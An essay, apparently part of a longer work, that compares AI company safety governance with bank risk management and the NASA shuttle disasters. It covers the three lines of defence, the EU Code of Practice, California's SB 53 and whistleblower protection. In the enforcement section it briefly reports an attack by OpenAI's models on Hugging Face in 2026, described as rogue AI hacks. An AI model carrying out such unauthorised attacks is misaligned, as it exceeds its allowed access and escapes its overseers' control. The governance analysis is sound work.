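Suppose a bank's lending desk wants to lend $50 million to a property developer. The desk is the first line: it makes the loan, earns the profit and is responsible for the losses. The second line is the risk department, which limits how much the bank may lend to developers, checks the desk's estimates and challenges any that look too optimistic. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the risk department's methods work, but do not judge the loan itself. They report to the board so that executives cannot tone down their findings.

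Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out an equivalent for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The table applies this scheme to Heron, the imaginary model that scored above its maker's threshold for helping someone make a pathogen.

| Line | In a bank | In an AI company | Task in Heron's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lending and trading desks | Research and product managers, up to the chief technology or science officer | Reduce the danger and answer for what remains |
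| Second | Risk and compliance departments | A risk team under a chief risk officer, with legal and compliance staff | Check the tests and challenge a mild reading of the score |
| Third | Internal audit | Internal auditors who understand AI | Tell the board whether the company's process could have missed or softened the result |

Under this scheme, many safety researchers would belong to the first line. Someone who trains Heron to refuse questions about pathogens is managing the research division's risk, so someone else should decide whether the refusals are good enough. Schuett advised companies against making their technical safety, ethics or policy teams the second line, because these teams rarely saw risk management as their responsibility.

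The third line, internal audit, exists because directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, interview staff and look for people who follow a safety framework only superficially. The OpenAI directors' distrust of Sam Altman's reports in the 2023 board crisis is the kind of problem internal audit is meant to solve, though Schuett does not claim that auditors would have prevented the crisis.

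Most large listed companies say they use the three lines model. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that when several people share responsibility, none of them takes it, and that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Several departments approved Meta's chatbot rules, which is a fair example of the first problem. The evidence is better for parts of the model, particularly chief risk officers at banks.

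### What happened to banks with stronger risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also depended on whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with financial experience and met more often than average.

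The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% to 13.2% less tail risk the following year (roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points), depending on the statistical method. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. Having a chief risk officer was not enough, because every bank in the sample had one by 2008.

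The score left out whom the risk officer reported to. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined this. Its sample included 372 American banks, but the reporting line was known for only about 85, mostly large ones. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than the others, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the paper's other measures of risk governance made no detectable difference. Having more independent directors did not help and was sometimes associated with worse results.

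This is about as close as research comes to addressing where an AI company should put its safety staff, but it doesn't prove that the reporting line caused the better results. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a direct line to the board. If so, giving the risk officer at a reckless bank the same direct line would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered the largest losses during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, so their attitude to risk seems to have persisted despite the losses.

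Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations by comparing each bank with itself over time. When a bank's score rose, its tail risk tended to fall the next year, so a fixed culture cannot fully explain the link. But a bank could still have become more cautious and changed both together. Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule this out because they had no valid statistical instrument, meaning something that changed the reporting line without otherwise affecting performance.

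Aebi and colleagues also gave one reason a good risk officer may be hard to keep. Before the crisis, an officer who made a bank take less risk would have lowered its returns relative to its competitors, and shareholders might have objected. An AI company that delays a model while its rivals launch theirs is in a similar position, except that it may never find out whether the delay prevented any harm.

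### A limit that doubled overnight

JPMorgan Chase had separate risk officers, written limits and a group that reviewed its financial models. It still lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives traded from London, in the affair known as the London Whale. In 2013, a US Senate subcommittee reported that the office responsible had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

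In January the office exceeded its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. The bank then adopted a new method of calculation that roughly halved the figure for the same positions, which left the traders plenty of room to add more. An analyst in the same office had developed the method, which relied on spreadsheets that contained errors, and the bank's reviewers had approved it.

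This failure should worry AI companies more than a failure at a bank with no risk department. This bank's risk department received the warnings, but it relied on a measure developed by the people it was supposed to restrain, and it let them change that measure when it became inconvenient. Anthropic better explained its late changes to its security standard and its automated-research threshold, but they raise the same problem.

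### Challenger and the engineers who said no

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and cold stiffened the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. The engineers did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest launch temperature for which they had data.

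NASA had already postponed the flight several times. Its booster managers attacked the engineers' reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for a break to confer, during which a senior manager told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

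The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the president, found that the officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' advice. The safety finding stopped one or two levels below the person who could act on it. Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. At Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, safety staff reported to the engineering directorate whose work they were supposed to check.

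The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed NASA's rules rather than simply given in to the schedule. She argued that they and the engineers had together come to regard damaged seals as normal because earlier shuttles had returned safely. If she is right, safety staff who reported to a different boss would have helped only if they had not also come to see the damage as normal.

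### Columbia and the technical authority

After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the agency's administrator. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. A piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers asked for images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers refused, partly because they considered foam strikes a maintenance problem. The damaged wing failed when Columbia returned on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

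The Columbia Accident Investigation Board again found schedule pressure. NASA had promised to complete a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to that date. The board also found that the safety office was independent largely in name, because safety staff in the field depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. Engineers worried about the wing had to prove it was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe.

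The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only the authority could waive them, so a project manager who wanted an exception would need approval from engineers outside the programme. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

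NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists for particular systems. In 2006 it moved much of the authority to engineers at its field centres, whose management chain was separate from that of the projects. This put them closer to the work, but also to colleagues who had launch dates to meet. Disagreements could then go up both chains as far as the administrator.

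In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off its fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections but overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July.

The launch went ahead, as the Challenger launch had, but this time the person who accepted the risk knew that his senior safety official had objected and why. Outsiders also knew about the objection, whereas OpenAI's rules do not guarantee that outsiders will find out when its chief executive overrules the Safety Advisory Group.

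The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, which is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more without a loss.

### Four roles in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to it.

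The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks signatories to allocate four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Who should have it | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board, above all three |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product, and the managers under them | First |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product | Second |
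| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the oversight body | Third |

The third row is the strictest. Under it, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could own the risk but could not be the executive who monitors it, because the officer has always held a top technical job as well. Mia Glaese could not be the monitoring executive at OpenAI either, because she is in charge of both research and safety. Either company could give the monitoring role to another executive.

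Separating research from monitoring is a strong default, but a company may be able to argue for a different arrangement. A company that fills all four roles as described is presumed to have met this part of the Code. A company can instead try to satisfy the underlying requirement, which is to define responsibilities clearly at every level, in a way that suits its own structure. Smaller companies get simpler versions of the roles.

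The Code also makes a company's management bodies responsible for giving people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped Superalignment, whose requests for chips were repeatedly unsuccessful. But the four roles do not determine who approves a launch. The monitoring executive must assess risk and support the people who manage it, but the Code does not require companies to give this executive a veto or a way to appeal to the board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not change who makes the release decision.

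### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about internal organisation. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. As enacted, the law requires these developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices and how they manage catastrophic risk from models that only their own staff use. It does not require a chief risk officer, an internal auditor or a board committee.

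A company could thus comply by writing that its chief executive decides everything, if that was true. The law constrains companies by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. If a company promised that an independent group would review each model and then skipped the review, the attorney general could sue. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

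In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a somewhat firmer rule that would have made large developers designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It is still stricter in some ways, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

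These laws require companies to say who is responsible and, in Europe, to separate some of the roles. None of them copies NASA's technical authority, so a company can still let the executive who wants a launch overrule the staff who oppose it.

### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report on what they have done, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's directors might have learned about the Bing test in India from such reports.

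The law's weakness is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. One of Heron's testers would probably be covered, but an engineer on the product team who found that managers had skipped a test might not be, and a contractor would not be.

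The protections also cover a narrow range of concerns. Ryan Beiermeister's objections to erotica in ChatGPT would hardly count as warnings of a catastrophic risk under SB 53. California's general employment law protects people who report suspected crimes and breaches of regulations, but neither law gives much protection to someone who objects to a lawful product that seems unwise. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general law, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

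In Europe, the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include a ban on retaliation and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. A company may point to these as indicators but need not adopt all of them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter thought existing legal protection was too limited and asked for a dedicated reporting channel, which the Commission opened in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

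### Enforcement so far

The first big test of SB 53 was the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026, which the law did not cover, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. He had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

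*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. A company under investigation has an interest in appearing cooperative, and it may also want its competitors to have to disclose the same things.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The subpoenaed documents could matter more than a fine, as documents did in New Mexico's case against Meta.

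The European penalties are larger. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. No fine under these powers or penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

### Where the comparison breaks down

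A bank can express most of its risks in money and check its estimates against years of data on prices and defaults. An AI company has no record of how often models like Heron have helped someone to make a pathogen. Schuett thought that methods for assessing the risks of advanced AI were much less developed than those in aviation or nuclear power. A bank's risk officer can show that a trader has exceeded a $95 million limit, but Heron's risk officer would have to defend a judgement against a research head who knows the model better.

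NASA is the closer parallel because the Challenger engineers also lacked a settled measure of risk. They had little data, and they knew that a seal had been damaged on a warm day, which temperature could not explain. They lost the argument largely because their managers treated this uncertainty as a reason to fly. A rule that delays a launch when safety is in doubt can work without a precise measure of risk, as long as someone is willing to enforce it when the doubt is vague and the delay is expensive.

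The shortage of independent experts is harder to solve. NASA could find engineers who understood the shuttle but worked outside its programme. But the people who best understand a new AI model have usually just spent months building it, and their colleagues in other teams may own shares in the same company. Schuett saw few candidates with experience of both AI and internal audit, and suggested that companies train some AI specialists in internal audit and some auditors in AI.

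The shortage affects some audits more than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Checking Heron's pathogen tests requires scarce specialists, and their answer may be out of date once someone finds a new way past Heron's refusals. An auditor from a bank could check whether the testers' finding reached the chief executive unaltered, since that takes access to documents and some persistence. In December 2025, the paper found little evidence that outside assessors were examining AI companies' governance at all, even though it rated governance audits the cheapest and least disruptive of the three.

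Another difference is speed, as the same paper puts major model releases roughly 110 days apart. An annual audit could therefore report on a model that the company had already replaced twice. Auditors would have to follow some releases as they happened, which would give executives more reason to complain that auditors were slowing the company down.

The bank studies also measured losses that shareholders themselves bear. If Heron helped someone start an epidemic, nearly all the harm would fall on people with no stake in the company, so its directors could receive an accurate warning from an independent risk officer and still accept a risk that the public would refuse. Banks can impose losses on outsiders too, which is why governments have supervisors who can restrict a bank's business when its directors are too relaxed about risk. The EU has had comparable powers over AI developers only since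 August 2026.
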